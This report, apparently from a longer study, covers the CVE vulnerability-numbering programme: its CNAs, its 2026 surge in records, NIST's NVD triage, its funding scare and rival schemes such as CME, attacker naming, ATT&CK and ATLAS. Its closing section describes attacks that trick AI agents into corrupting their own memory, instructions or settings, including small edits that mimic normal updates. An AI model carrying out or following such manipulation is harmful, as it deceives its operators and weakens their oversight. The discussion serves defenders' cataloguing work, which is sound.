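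New counting rules do not apply to existing IDs, so old references keep working. But this also means the list contains IDs assigned under several sets of rules, so the number of vulnerabilities in 2005 is not directly comparable with the number today.

### Why organisations join

Joining is voluntary. The CVE Program (2020) stated that there was no fee or contract, at a time when 115 organisations from 22 countries were taking part. A CNA can publish an advisory with the ID already in it, without first revealing the details of the flaw to another organisation. It also hears about more flaws, because researchers who want an ID for one of its products have to contact it.

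Symfony's main gain from becoming a CNA was speed. It used to request IDs from GitHub, the code-hosting company, and some requests waited for weeks. In the months before Symfony became a CNA, the security company Checkmarx assigned the IDs. Those for serious flaws arrived in time for the release, and the rest came a few days later. Symfony now expects every advisory to have an ID on the day it is published. It made this commitment at the outset, so it is too early to know how well it will keep it.

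Smaller projects can share a CNA. In November 2026 the OpenJS Foundation announced that Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, now reserves and publishes all its IDs through the foundation's CNA. Express, webpack, Lodash and several other projects already did so. The foundation has built an interface for automating these steps, which any project it hosts can use. A project with a handful of volunteers can therefore get its IDs from people who know its code without becoming a CNA itself.

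Passbolt, which makes a password manager and became a numbering authority in December 2026, wanted to depend less on another organisation when preparing a disclosure. Goodtech's *Sécurité open source* (2026) reports that XWiki, a French software company that joined the same week, similarly wanted control over the timing of disclosure and more independence from American processes. Regulation may also play a part. Le Monde Informatique's *Scality devient autorité de numérotation CVE sous l’égide de l’ENISA* (2026) notes that Scality, another software company, joined two months after reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began to apply.

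National response teams have different motives because they mostly handle flaws in other people's products. CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's team, already received reports from researchers and negotiated disclosure dates with suppliers. It became a CNA to give those researchers a faster and clearer path from a report to an ID.

### Suppliers as judges of their own products

Under first refusal, the organisation with the most to lose from admitting a flaw is the first to decide whether it exists. Four of the Board's original members acknowledge in the anniversary report that some organisations are still reluctant to disclose flaws promptly because they fear how customers will react. An AI company that assigned identifiers to its own model's behaviour would have much the same conflict of interest.

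The rules limit what a reluctant supplier can do. Other CNAs don't have to accept its word that a vulnerability doesn't exist, and a Root can overrule it once the flaw is public. Since August 2026, a supplier also loses the right of first refusal if people can only request an ID from it by accepting terms that interfere with assigning IDs or publishing records. Without this rule, a supplier could make researchers promise silence before it would consider a report.

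These protections depend on somebody outside the supplier knowing about the flaw. If a supplier's own engineers find one and repair it quietly in the next update, nobody requests an ID and no deadline applies. CNAs should disclose flaws that could do significant harm or that require action from customers, but they are not required to. Enforcement is fairly undeveloped. The Board can revoke an organisation's CNA status for serious or repeated breaches, but the milder steps it discussed in September 2026 were still only a plan. Some Board members work for suppliers that are CNAs, so they help write the rules that their employers must follow.

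The programme has not always been strict about whom it admits. In *400 CNAs, Yay?*, a blog post about the programme's growth, Jericho (2024) complained that some organisations had become CNAs without any public advisories. Supplier CNAs must now have a public place to publish advisories, where people can read them without registering.

Taking the decision away from suppliers would create other problems. Researchers can build a reputation on the IDs they obtain, which gives them some reason to report trivial flaws or overstate serious ones. The anniversary report notes that IDs for open-source software can be inaccurate, with exaggerated severity, when nobody has consulted the maintainers. MITRE has no commercial interest in the outcome, and suggests that some discoverers prefer to deal with it for that reason. But MITRE usually knows less about a product than its developers do, and it has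 thousands of other requests to process.

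## What CVE achieved and where it is under strain

CVE IDs have become the usual way to refer to a software flaw. Scanners report them, software companies cite them in advisories, and administrators use them to find the right update. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials commit to supporting top vulnerability cataloging program* (2025) called the programme the worldwide de facto standard, with users ranging from private companies to national intelligence agencies.

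In August 2025, Chris Butera, a senior official at CISA, said the agency depends on CVE because it needs an "exact, unique way to identify" each flaw. Attackers had recently exploited Microsoft's SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents, in a case involving four CVE IDs, The Record reported. A customer who fixed one of the four flaws might still be open to attack through another, so "the SharePoint flaw" would have been too vague to act on.

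### What the shared name made possible

CVE now links vulnerability databases, as Mann and Christey proposed in 1999. In a post on Energy Central, Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, lists VulnDB, VulnCheck, Vulners, VulDB and OSS Index among the databases based on CVE. The best known is the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST. Alrich points out that the NVD depends on CVE much more than the reverse.

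Zero Day Clock, a public website about attacks on software flaws, shows what people can build with these IDs. It merges four lists of flaws that attackers are known to have used, kept by CISA, the EU's vulnerability database, CIRCL and the company VulnCheck, so that each flaw appears once. It also charts which flaws attackers try against decoy computers. In the first week of September 2026 these included CVE-2018-13379, a flaw in Fortinet's FortiOS with an ID from eight years earlier. The chart combines the decoys' traffic with each flaw's publication date, severity score and any known link to ransomware. A short program can now match such sources, which MITRE's staff would have had to do by hand in 1999.

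A CVE ID only connects information about a flaw, which other people have to produce. Severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. The catalogue may prompt a government agency to repair a flaw quickly, while the CVE ID helps staff find the flaw on their own machines. It is hard to say how many break-ins the ID has prevented by itself, because defenders nearly always use it with other information.

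Security teams also need more than a severity score. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that they should consider whether attackers are using a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed, and how much a break-in would harm the business. CISA took a similar view in June 2026, when it ordered federal agencies to base their patching deadlines on several factors.

### From 321 records a year to 100,000

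| Period | CVE Records published | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 321 | under 1 |
| 2016 | about 6,500 | 18 |
| 2020 | about 18,300 | 50 |
| 2025 | 48,150 | 132 |
| 2026, to 14 November | 97,664 | 308 |

The last two totals come from CVE.ICU, a website that counts CVE Records, as reported in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). VulnCheck counts slightly differently and had already reached 100,222 on 13 November. On either count, the 2026 total was more than twice the total for all of 2025, with several weeks of the year left.

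The number of new CVE records in 2026 exceeded forecasts. In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that FIRST, an association of incident response teams, had forecast about 50,000 for the year, and Jerry Gamblin of Cisco had forecast 70,135. By 18 September there were already more than 67,000, and the website CVEForecast.org projected 96,000 by the end of December, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*. The total passed 96,000 about six weeks early, after CNAs published roughly 540 records a day between mid-September and mid-November.

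A widely repeated figure for the earlier growth may be too high. NIST (2026) reported that submissions to the NVD increased by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or to about 3.6 times their 2020 level. Published records grew to only about 2.6 times their 2020 level over the same period. NIST may have meant that the 2025 figure was 263% of the 2020 figure, an increase of 163%.

### How much of the growth is due to AI

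Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks that AI-assisted searching accounts for "a majority of what we're seeing". This is an informed judgement rather than a count, and existing counts cover only part of the field. By 9 November, VulnCheck had attributed 442 CVE IDs, about 0.5% of the year's total, to Anthropic and its Glasswing programme. If Bressers is right, most AI-assisted finds must come from the many other researchers and companies that now search code with AI tools. Cornelißen gives the same explanation.

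According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, the company's threat researchers similarly found that AI was changing both the types of flaws people discover and the pace of discovery. They counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Large software companies now have to fix flaws in huge batches. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, links to a report that Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed 1,411 flaws.

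Zero Day Clock notes that published records increased partly because the CVE Program let more organisations issue IDs. This probably explains a good deal of the rise after 2016, but it cannot explain much of the jump in 2026, because the number of these organisations (CNAs) grew by only about 30% between September 2024 and August 2026, from 408 to a little over 530.

The programme is adapting to AI companies as a new source of reports. In August 2026 a CISA official described a planned pilot that would let selected AI companies assign CVE IDs to flaws they find with their own models.

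Most of the newly discovered flaws will probably never be used in an attack. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, but this share has stayed stable as the total has grown, so defenders have more work. If the share applies to each year's new records, it amounts to about 670 flaws for 2025 and 1,400 for 2026 up to mid-November. Google's much lower count also rose, from 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Google attributed the increase mainly to attackers exploiting already public flaws sooner. Its researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a repair, which can reveal the flaw in the old version.

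### What the National Vulnerability Database stopped doing

The NVD takes in every published CVE Record. Until 2026, NIST also aimed to analyse each one and add details, including a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST writes that list in Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard machine-readable format.

The list of affected products matters because many scanners rely on it instead of testing for flaws directly. They read the name and version of each program on a computer, look them up in a vulnerability database, and report the matching CVE IDs. If nobody has entered the affected product in machine-readable form, the scanner may report nothing, even though the flaw has an ID and a good description in English.

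NIST has had a large backlog of CVE records to analyse since early 2024. In 2025 it analysed nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, but about 48,000 new ones were published. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE record. It now gives priority to flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, flaws in software used by the federal government, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. Other records still go into the NVD, but NIST marks them "Not Scheduled", as it did with its backlog of records from before 1 March 2026. None of those older records were in CISA's catalogue, because NIST had always analysed exploited flaws first.

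NIST made two other changes to save time. It no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the CNA has already provided one, and it re-examines an updated record only if the update affects NIST's analysis. Users can email NIST to request an analysis or a second score. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some flaws with a large impact.

These changes seem reasonable because most flaws are never exploited, but they rely on someone knowing early which ones matter. A flaw in a product that the US government does not use might get no analysis until attackers have exploited it. The changes also move work to CNAs, since their scores and product details are now often the only ones in the NVD.

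To find a more lasting solution, NIST asked the public in August 2026 how to modernise the NVD for an era of AI-powered research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2026) proposes four structural changes intended to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem.

CVE IDs continued to work throughout because they never depended on NIST's analysis. But a security team facing 100,000 new IDs a year cannot tell from the IDs alone which ones apply to its own computers. A behaviour identifier for AI agents would have the same limitation. Defenders could cite it in a report straight away, but to find the behaviour in their own logs they would need a description that software could match, and somebody would have to keep writing those descriptions.

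### Problems with the records

Alrich considers missing product identifiers the CVE programme's most important problem. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), he says that a huge and growing share of new records have no machine-readable software identifier. He gives no figure, and he leads a group that promotes one such identifier, the PURL, for commercial software. His claim is still plausible, because NIST no longer tries to add product lists to every record.

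CVE Records must name a product, but people can write the same product's name in several ways. One CNA might write "Acme Server" and another "Acme Web Server 2", and a program could not determine whether both names refer to the same product. CVE was created in 1999 to solve this problem for flaws, and CPE and PURL are competing attempts to solve it for products.

Weakness classes are also unreliable, and CNAs may now leave them unassigned for a time. Researchers should therefore be careful when using them to study which kinds of mistake are becoming more common, especially with recent records.

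Duplicates are harder to quantify. HSSEDI's 2016 estimate was six missed cases of shared code a year. Scaling that to the current number of records would give about 90 for 2026 so far. The true number could well be higher, because many more CNAs now assign IDs and cannot see each other's unpublished reports. Even several hundred duplicates would be well under 1% of the year's records, so missing product identifiers probably cause more trouble.

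When a CVE record is late, people are left citing an ID that has no details yet. These delays matter more than they used to because attackers can now turn a published fix into a working attack very quickly.

Defenders would benefit from regular public figures on all of these problems. Caitlin Condon, who leads research at VulnCheck, told Starks that many useful measures of quality could be calculated today but "simply aren't shared publicly". The CVE Consumer Working Group's draft *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework* is one effort to decide what to measure. The group starts from the tasks people perform with CVE Records and has listed 19 roles in seven sectors. For each task, it asks what information a person needs and what problems that information can have, then defines a measure that a computer can calculate. For instance, an administrator deciding whether to install an update needs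 to know which versions are affected. The list of versions might be missing or too vague for software to interpret, and the group could count each failure separately.

CISA published its own framework in late September 2026, arguing that CVE was moving from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era". The framework divides quality into governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. CISA's suggested measures include the share of records that meet defined criteria, how often CNAs have to correct a record after publication, and how quickly the programme resolves conflicts of interest. CISA set no targets or deadlines for these measures.

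Outside experts mostly supported the aims but were unconvinced by the plan. Condon described it as the basis for a future framework. Alrich said he supported everything in it, along with "the flag, motherhood and apple pie", but that none of it would fix the missing identifiers. Brian Fox, a co-founder of the software company Sonatype, said that people had been working around poor records for decades and that he would believe in a Quality Era when he saw the data improve. These are fair criticisms. CISA, which pays for the programme, could presumably have published current error rates alongside the framework so that readers could check progress against them.

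### The contract that nearly ended

In April 2025, MITRE warned that US government funding for its work on CVE was about to expire. CISA extended the contract within hours. A CISA official later said that an internal review of contracts had briefly delayed the renewal and that operations continued without disruption, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* (2025) reports that the extension was for 11 months, until March 2026.

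The scare drew attention to the programme's dependence on a single contract, which the growth in CNAs had not fixed. Hundreds of organisations on several continents assigned CVE IDs, but they all reserved them through systems that MITRE ran under that contract with one US agency. If it had lapsed, CNAs worldwide could have lost their supply of IDs. O'Flaherty notes that many experts criticised the programme as a single point of failure.

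Several members of the CVE Board responded by announcing a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, that could take over the programme. Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025) described the foundation's possible role as collecting, cataloguing and managing CVEs.

CISA wanted to stay in charge of CVE, and in September 2025 it published a strategy that opposed privatising the programme. The strategy called for CVE to remain vendor-neutral and publicly maintained, though CISA was also considering ways to diversify the funding. Nick Andersen, the agency's head of cybersecurity, made the same case in a blog post, writing that leadership of the programme "belongs to CISA" (Andersen, in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*). A non-profit funded by software companies might indeed find it awkward to overrule those companies. But CISA's own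 budget has been cut, and some experts doubt that it is still the right organisation to run CVE.

The programme kept running after the extension ran out, but it still depends on CISA's funding, the dependence that caused the 2025 scare. In August 2026, CISA was still its only federal sponsor and MITRE still operated it. Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member who used to work at CISA, wrote in a post for the security company runZero (2026) that CISA pays for the programme from year to year.

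### A proposal to put CVE into law

Two members of the US House of Representatives, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, tried to make the arrangement more permanent in 2026 by proposing an amendment to the annual defence bill that would establish CVE in law under CISA. Money that Congress provided for the programme could stay available until spent, and CISA could also accept voluntary contributions from abroad.

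The amendment would change who runs CVE. Beardsley explains that the Board currently governs itself and has 24 seats, three of them held by CISA. The new Board would have 15 members, with permanent seats for CISA, NIST and the top-level Roots. CISA's director would appoint the other members and could remove them only for specified reasons, such as neglect of duty. At least five of the first appointees would have to come from the existing Board. CISA and NIST would also have to write a ten-year plan to modernise CVE and the NVD.

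Beardsley liked some of this, and said he was "desperate" for the Board to have real authority to make MITRE improve the programme's website and its data requirements. He also thought problems such as handling reports at AI scale could not wait for a ten-year plan. CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik welcomed the idea of legal recognition but warned against specifying too closely how the programme should work. For example, the pilot for AI companies might need people with AI expertise in its leadership, and rigid membership rules could get in the way.

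The amendment has not become law. Beardsley reports that it was in a package of amendments cleared for debate in late June, but the House voted down the rules for that debate on 30 June. Government Executive reported in August that the House Rules Committee had not selected the amendment for the floor, so it did not get a vote in July. The Senate's version of the bill did not mention CVE when Beardsley wrote, so supporters would need to add the proposal back during negotiations between the two chambers or try again with another bill.

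### Rival identifiers

Beardsley worried mainly that other countries might build their own systems if the amendment made CVE an explicit function of the US government. He feared "re-Balkanizing" vulnerability numbering after more than 25 years of work to unify it. He also noted that other countries cooperate happily with NASA and the US weather agency, so a split is far from certain.

Europe has so far chosen to work within CVE. ENISA's European Vulnerability Database has its own numbers, but the agency's Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho stressed in August 2026 that it relies on CVE IDs and does not compete with them. About a fifth of CNAs are European. Carvalho favours a federated programme in which organisations in Europe, Japan and perhaps other regions would each oversee the CNAs in their region. This would spread supervision more widely but would not by itself replace American funding.

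Luxembourg's CIRCL has gone further with GCVE, a decentralised numbering system launched in April 2025. Each participating organisation receives its own number and includes it in the identifiers it issues, so two organisations can't accidentally issue the same identifier and neither has to reserve identifiers from a central body. Existing CVE IDs are assigned the number 0, so CVE-2025-6514 becomes GCVE-0-2025-6514.

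GCVE would keep working if any one organisation closed, whereas CVE might not. But under GCVE, two organisations can more easily give the same flaw different identifiers, and someone then has to notice the duplicate and record it. CVE also has duplicates, but it has Roots that can settle disputes and a rule for choosing which ID to keep. Alrich has proposed another alternative, a global vulnerability database, and concedes that it might cost as much as CVE.

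## Earlier schemes for naming malware, attackers and attack techniques

MITRE tried to repeat CVE's success with malware (malicious programs such as viruses and worms). Its Common Malware Enumeration (CME) is the closest precedent for a list of agent behaviours, because it gave public numbers to things that attackers build and release on purpose. MITRE issued 39 numbers, the last in January 2007. Other schemes name the groups behind attacks or the techniques they use, and defenders still rely on both kinds.

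### One virus, five names

In 2005 Vesselin Bontchev, an antivirus researcher who helped write the industry's naming rules, described a user who ran several virus scanners on one machine. The scanners reported the same virus under five names: Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish. When she removed one, the other four vanished as well, and she concluded that they had noticed its removal and were hiding.

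The industry already had a naming scheme, which Bontchev and two colleagues in CARO, an informal group of antivirus researchers, drew up in 1991. It groups malware into families by similarity of code. Win32/MyDoom.BQ, for example, is variant BQ of the MyDoom family and runs on Windows. While there were fewer than about 10,000 known malicious programs, the three also met at conferences to agree on a name for each one. By 2005 there were probably close to 250,000, and more than 5,000 new ones often appeared in a month.

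Without those meetings, the scheme covered how to construct a name but not how to decide which program it belonged to. One scanner could call a virus MyDoom.BQ and another could call it MyDoom.ED without either name breaking the rules. Bontchev thought only a reliable identification tool or a complete reference collection of malware could settle such cases. Such tools existed for only a few kinds of malware, such as viruses in Word documents. A reference collection needed a team of independent experts, but antivirus companies already employed nearly everyone qualified.

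The confusion did most harm during large outbreaks. In spring 2004, at least three variants of the Netsky worm and new variants of Mydoom and Bagle appeared within a couple of days. *The Common Malware Enumeration (CME) initiative* (Kuo and Beck, 2005) describes how network administrators struggled to work out whether they were protected. According to Virus Bulletin's *Synchronized malware identification for the new year* (2004), the US Department of Homeland Security announced a numbering scheme modelled on CVE that November, in a letter that Symantec, Microsoft, McAfee and Trend Micro also signed. The department's emergency response team, US-CERT, sponsored the scheme, CME, and MITRE ran it.

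### How a sample got a number

Under CME, each company would keep its own name for a piece of malware and add the shared number to it. One product might report "NewOutbreak.A!M-555" and another "OldFamily.CC!M-555", and a user with both products would know that both had found the same malware.

Only a small group of organisations, mostly antivirus companies, could request a number. A member that found a serious new outbreak filled in a web form and uploaded a sample of the malware. The system normally issued a number at once and sent the encrypted sample to the other members. MITRE later published the number with a short description and a list of the companies' names for the malware.

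Common Malware Enumeration (CME) required a sample of a piece of malware before assigning it a number. The Slammer worm of 2003 fitted into a single network packet and left no file behind, so it could not have received a number until somebody had captured that packet.

Common Malware Enumeration picked its numbers at random so that nobody could guess the next one and use it early. The numbers also had no year, because CVE's users had been drawing wrong conclusions from the year in CVE IDs. MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration Initiative Press Q&A* announced that CVE would drop the year too, but CVE never did.

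A CME number referred to a "threat", which could include many files. The Nimda worm, for example, spread by email, through infected web pages and through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. Antivirus products detected these parts separately and might give each its own name, but all the parts would have had the same CME number.

According to *The CME Process* (Beck, 2006), MITRE intended to number only malware that was likely to confuse users, posed a considerable risk to them, or had attracted a lot of media coverage.

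### Duplicates and variants

Several companies usually found a new worm at about the same time, so the system stopped issuing numbers automatically for two hours after issuing one. A member who submitted a sample during that time saw a list of recent requests instead. Analysts at the member companies then compared the samples. If the samples matched, the second company used the existing number; otherwise, a trusted member could override the block and get a new one. MITRE called this work "deconfliction", a military term, and Beck considered it the hardest part of assigning a number.

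Two variants counted as different threats if their code differed by even one byte, so a new port number or a new fixed subject line was enough. But a worm that generated random subject lines remained one threat, and so did a program whose author had changed only how it was compressed. Beck calculated that the Bagle programs circulating on 1 March 2005 would have needed five numbers.

A file that a threat downloaded shared the threat's number, but only if the attacker had uploaded it within 48 hours of the outbreak, because MITRE wanted to limit how many files one number could cover. A file that two threats downloaded had two numbers.

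CVE treats flaws as separate if a programmer could fix them separately, whereas CME treated malware samples as separate threats unless their code was identical. Two analysts applying CME's test to the same files should get the same answer, but an attacker could create a new threat, in CME's sense, with a trivial edit.

MITRE did not apply the test consistently. It also allowed one number for many minor variants that together caused serious trouble. Beck's example was CME-540, for the dozens of programs that exploited a flaw in Windows Plug and Play in August 2005. Yet MITRE's published list has nine other numbers for programs that exploited the same flaw. Another single number, CME-766, covers eight of Microsoft's malware names.

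A CME number was sometimes of little help in identifying malware. On 14 August 2006, MITRE assigned CME-482 and CME-762 to two worms and gave both numbers the same description. Microsoft and Sophos had separate names for the worms, but Symantec called both W32.Wargbot, so a Symantec customer who saw that name could not tell which CME number applied.

In WeLiveSecurity's *Malware classification and the lovely bones* (2010), David Harley of the antivirus company ESET explained why such mismatches were hard to avoid. A product's name for malware might reflect how the product detected it, for instance by the way it spread, so one name could cover several programs and one program could trigger several names. A shared number works well when many names refer to one object, but Harley thought malware had mostly become "many-to-many".

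### What the critics said

MITRE and US-CERT officially launched CME on 5 October 2005. Roberts (2005) reported in *Malware Naming Plan Gets Chilly Reception* that a presentation at an antivirus conference in Dublin that day turned into an argument. Bontchev called the plan "impossible to achieve". He said that 73% of software flaws had lacked a CVE number when he last looked, and that viruses were far more numerous than flaws.

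Nick FitzGerald, an analyst who took part in CME, replied that members would limit themselves and could not submit even 20 or 30 samples a month. CME stayed small enough to manage, but at a rate of 5,000 new malicious programs a month, the 25 numbers it assigned for 2005 covered about one program in 2,400.

Timing was a more damaging problem. Suppliers or researchers usually announce a software flaw with a description and often a fix, whereas attackers release malware unannounced. In *No Solution at Hand for the Malware Naming Mess*, Seltzer (2005) pointed out that antivirus companies spend the first hours of an outbreak working out what they are looking at. In *CME Malware Naming System Never Had a Chance*, published the following March, Seltzer (2006) added that it could take hours to establish that an outbreak was serious enough to deserve a number, and by then every company had named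 it.

The dates on MITRE's list support him. CME-540 is dated 17 August 2005, but the other nine numbers for Plug and Play malware are dated 25 August.

In one case, there was enough time for people to start using the number. MITRE numbered the worm CME-24 on 24 January 2006, and it was not due to start destroying files until 3 February. Seltzer conceded that some people used the number in the meantime. Newspapers, however, preferred "Kama Sutra", after one of the worm's email messages.

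Critics also doubted that companies wanted the scheme to work. Researchers enjoyed naming the malware they found. A shared number would make it easier to see which company had reacted first to an outbreak, and Seltzer suspected that the largest companies had little to gain from this. The evidence is mixed. Microsoft included the CME number in its name for 37 of the 39 threats. On MITRE's list, none of the names from Symantec, Sophos, Kaspersky and Trend Micro included the number, though these companies may have cited it in their online descriptions.

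CME numbers had no meaning, so they also did not show which malware was related. Most people would guess that Sober.A and Sober.B were related, but CME-123 and CME-124 might have nothing in common. CVE has the same limitation, but it probably mattered more for malware, because a new member of a known family often needs similar methods of detection and removal.

### Why CME ended

According to *CME Web Site Moved to Archive Status*, MITRE archived the CME site because malware had shifted since late 2006 from worldwide outbreaks to local, targeted attacks, so the public had much less need for common names.

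The list fits that date fairly well. MITRE assigned 25 numbers in 2005, ten of them for the Plug and Play malware, and 11 in 2006. After 3 November 2006 it assigned only one more, CME-711, for the Storm Worm. But MITRE would also have assigned fewer numbers if members had lost interest and stopped sending samples, so the dates alone cannot show that MITRE was right. Seltzer had already observed in March 2006 that major outbreaks were becoming rare.

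Storm fits MITRE's explanation poorly because people still needed a common name for it. MITRE's *News & Events (2007 Archive)* (2007) quotes a CNET article from April, when the worm had returned and various companies were calling it Peacoan, Fudip, Tibs and Zhelatin. The reporter used CME-711 as intended, to connect the names.

Large outbreaks continued after Storm. The Conficker worm, which companies also called Downadup and Kido, infected millions of computers from late 2008. NotPetya spread around the world in 2017. G DATA's *Malware family naming hell is our own fault* (2021) lists twelve names for it and notes that no organisation keeps a complete list of malware names. Zeltser, in *Malware naming approaches*, accepted that a scheme like CME was impractical but thought that common names would still help with malware that affects many people.

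Other researchers emphasised the difficulty of the task. Bureau and Harley (2008) found naming "nearly useless" even for some well-known malware, because analysts could no longer reliably match samples to names. Roel Schouwenberg, a researcher at Kaspersky, told Seltzer that the company was by then receiving tens of thousands of unique samples a day. Myers (2009), in *Malware without a name is still malware*, wrote that some malware updated itself by remote control, so an analyst's description could be out of date before it was finished. Companies resorted to phrases such as "differing versions have differing file sizes".

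Seltzer (2008), in *CME RIP*, argued that either CME had failed to provide new numbers that people had needed since January 2007, or people had not needed them and the project was misconceived. He favoured the second explanation, which is close to MITRE's. The decline in mass outbreaks probably explains why CME stopped when it did, while the critics' points about speed and matching seem to explain why it had achieved so little by then. Those problems would have remained if the outbreaks had continued.

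The critics' explanation is also the more worrying for anyone who wants to number agent behaviour. Defenders get no more warning of an agent's attack than victims got of a worm, and an agent can vary its actions more easily than most malware in 2006 could vary its code.

MITRE moved CME's staff and contacts into MAEC, a project to describe malware rather than number it. *The MAEC™ Language Overview* (Beck, Kirillov and Chase, 2014) presents a standard format for describing malware by its behaviours, the traces it leaves and its patterns of attack. Two analysts who use the format can compare descriptions point by point without first agreeing that they have the same program.

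### Names for attackers

Security companies also name the groups that carry out attacks, and here too a single group tends to have several names. The group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, for example, is also known as Cozy Bear, APT29 and UNC2452.

Companies' names for attackers differ partly because of branding and partly because each company names what it can see, which depends on whose computers it protects. One company may see a group's emails and another its activity inside a victim's network. CrowdStrike, a security company, adds that analysts differ in how much evidence they require before they attribute two sets of attacks to one group. Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report Volume 2025 Number 4* (2025) notes that two companies can match their names if they have observed the same activity, but that even this is not always straightforward.

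In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a table that matches their names for the groups they both track. Analysts from the two companies compared their evidence directly and agreed on more than 80 groups. Earlier tables had mostly come from outsiders who guessed at the matches from published reports, so this one should be more accurate.

The table did not create common names. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* ruled out a single standard, and CrowdStrike considered one impractical and perhaps impossible. Both companies kept their own systems. Google and Palo Alto Networks were due to contribute, but in July 2026 Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* introduced another set of names, meant to unify the systems of the company's Mandiant and Threat Analysis Group teams. Just Security's *Call Them What They Are*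 complained that the public still had no shared list that was independent of the vendors. CVE provided such a list for flaws, and competing companies could adopt it partly because it was neutral.

Even a perfect list of groups would not identify the agents they use. In October 2026, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reported that a group it calls Storm-0940 had used ARTEX, an AI attack framework. Two weeks later, Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reported that Storm-3358, which attacks for money, had been using it against financial companies. A defender who recognised ARTEX could not tell from that alone which group was responsible.

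### Numbering techniques

MITRE ATT&CK avoids the question of who or what is behind an attack, because it numbers techniques.

Password guessing, for instance, is T1110.001. T1110 is brute force, which covers several ways of getting a password by trial and error. The suffix distinguishes guessing from related methods such as password spraying (T1110.003), in which an attacker tries one common password on many accounts. All of these fall under "credential access", which is a tactic, ATT&CK's term for an attacker's immediate goal.

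The rest of the entry describes the technique and the systems it works on. It gives examples of groups and programs that have used it, with references to published reports, and offers advice on detection and prevention. The examples have their own identifiers, which begin with G for groups and S for software.

A team at MITRE decides which techniques to include in ATT&CK. Anyone can propose one, and the team generally looks for evidence that real attackers have used it. To decide whether a proposal is a new technique or another example of an existing one, the team considers what the attacker is trying to achieve, how the steps differ, and whether defenders would need different methods to detect or stop it. ATT&CK has no single test comparable to CVE's "independently fixable", but one central team needs an exact rule less than the hundreds of organisations that assign CVE identifiers do. MITRE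 usually publishes a new version twice a year, which would be far too slow for CVE but is quick enough for a list of general methods.

Techniques sometimes need splitting, and in 2020 MITRE reorganised the whole ATT&CK catalogue by introducing suffixes to number the subdivisions. Brute force kept the number T1110 and gained narrower entries beneath it, so a 2019 report that cites T1110 is still correct but less specific than it could now be.

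MITRE gave other entries new numbers. Attackers' use of PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, changed from T1086 to T1059.001. MITRE marks the old entry "revoked" and points to its replacement, so software can translate the reference automatically. When MITRE retires an entry that has no exact replacement, it marks the entry "deprecated". It deprecated T1064, "Scripting", which was too broad, so anyone who finds that number in an old report has to read the text to decide which current technique applies.

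### Do analysts choose the same number?

A technique number is only useful as a shared name if different people assign it in the same way. *How Does Endpoint Detection Use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud et al., 2024) tests this on the rules that security products use to detect attacks, many of which are labelled with ATT&CK numbers. It compares three commercial sets of rules, from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, with a public set named Sigma. For 37 specific threats covered by at least two of the sets, the numbers often differed. Two products with rules labelled with the same technique did not necessarily detect the same real attacks.

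Some of this disagreement is legitimate. An attacker who runs a PowerShell command to copy saved passwords is both using PowerShell and stealing credentials. Each technique has its own number, so one company may label the command and another the theft. The study also compared finished products, so it does not show how often two analysts would disagree about the same report. Even so, the study suggests that one company's technique number is weak evidence of what another company would call the same event.

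CVE has a similar problem with weakness classes, since analysts also have to fit an event into a general category. A CVE ID is easier to reuse correctly, because a CNA makes the judgement once and everybody else copies the result.

### What ATLAS adds

MITRE designed ATT&CK for attacks on ordinary computer systems. Its ATLAS framework uses the same structure for attacks on AI, with identifiers that begin with AML. ATLAS includes techniques with no close equivalent in conventional hacking, such as planting false information in an agent's memory to change how the agent behaves later.

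*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two catalogues can be combined. It covers attacks in which an attacker tricks an agent into corrupting its own memory, instructions or settings. The ATLAS number identifies what is corrupted, with AML.T0080.000 for memory, the broader AML.T0080 for instructions and AML.T0081 for settings. The ATT&CK number identifies what happens to the file, such as T1070.004 for deletion. If an attacker got an agent to delete its memory file, an analyst could record both AML.T0080.000 and T1070.004, which would be more informative than either number alone.

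The pair would still omit two other distinctions that Chen and colleagues draw between attacks. One is the size of the edit, from a whole file down to four bytes or fewer, and the other is its timing, from a single change to a slow series of small ones. They had to add these distinctions themselves because the catalogue entries are broader. The distinctions mattered for their purposes because a tiny edit can look much like the agent's normal updates to its own files.

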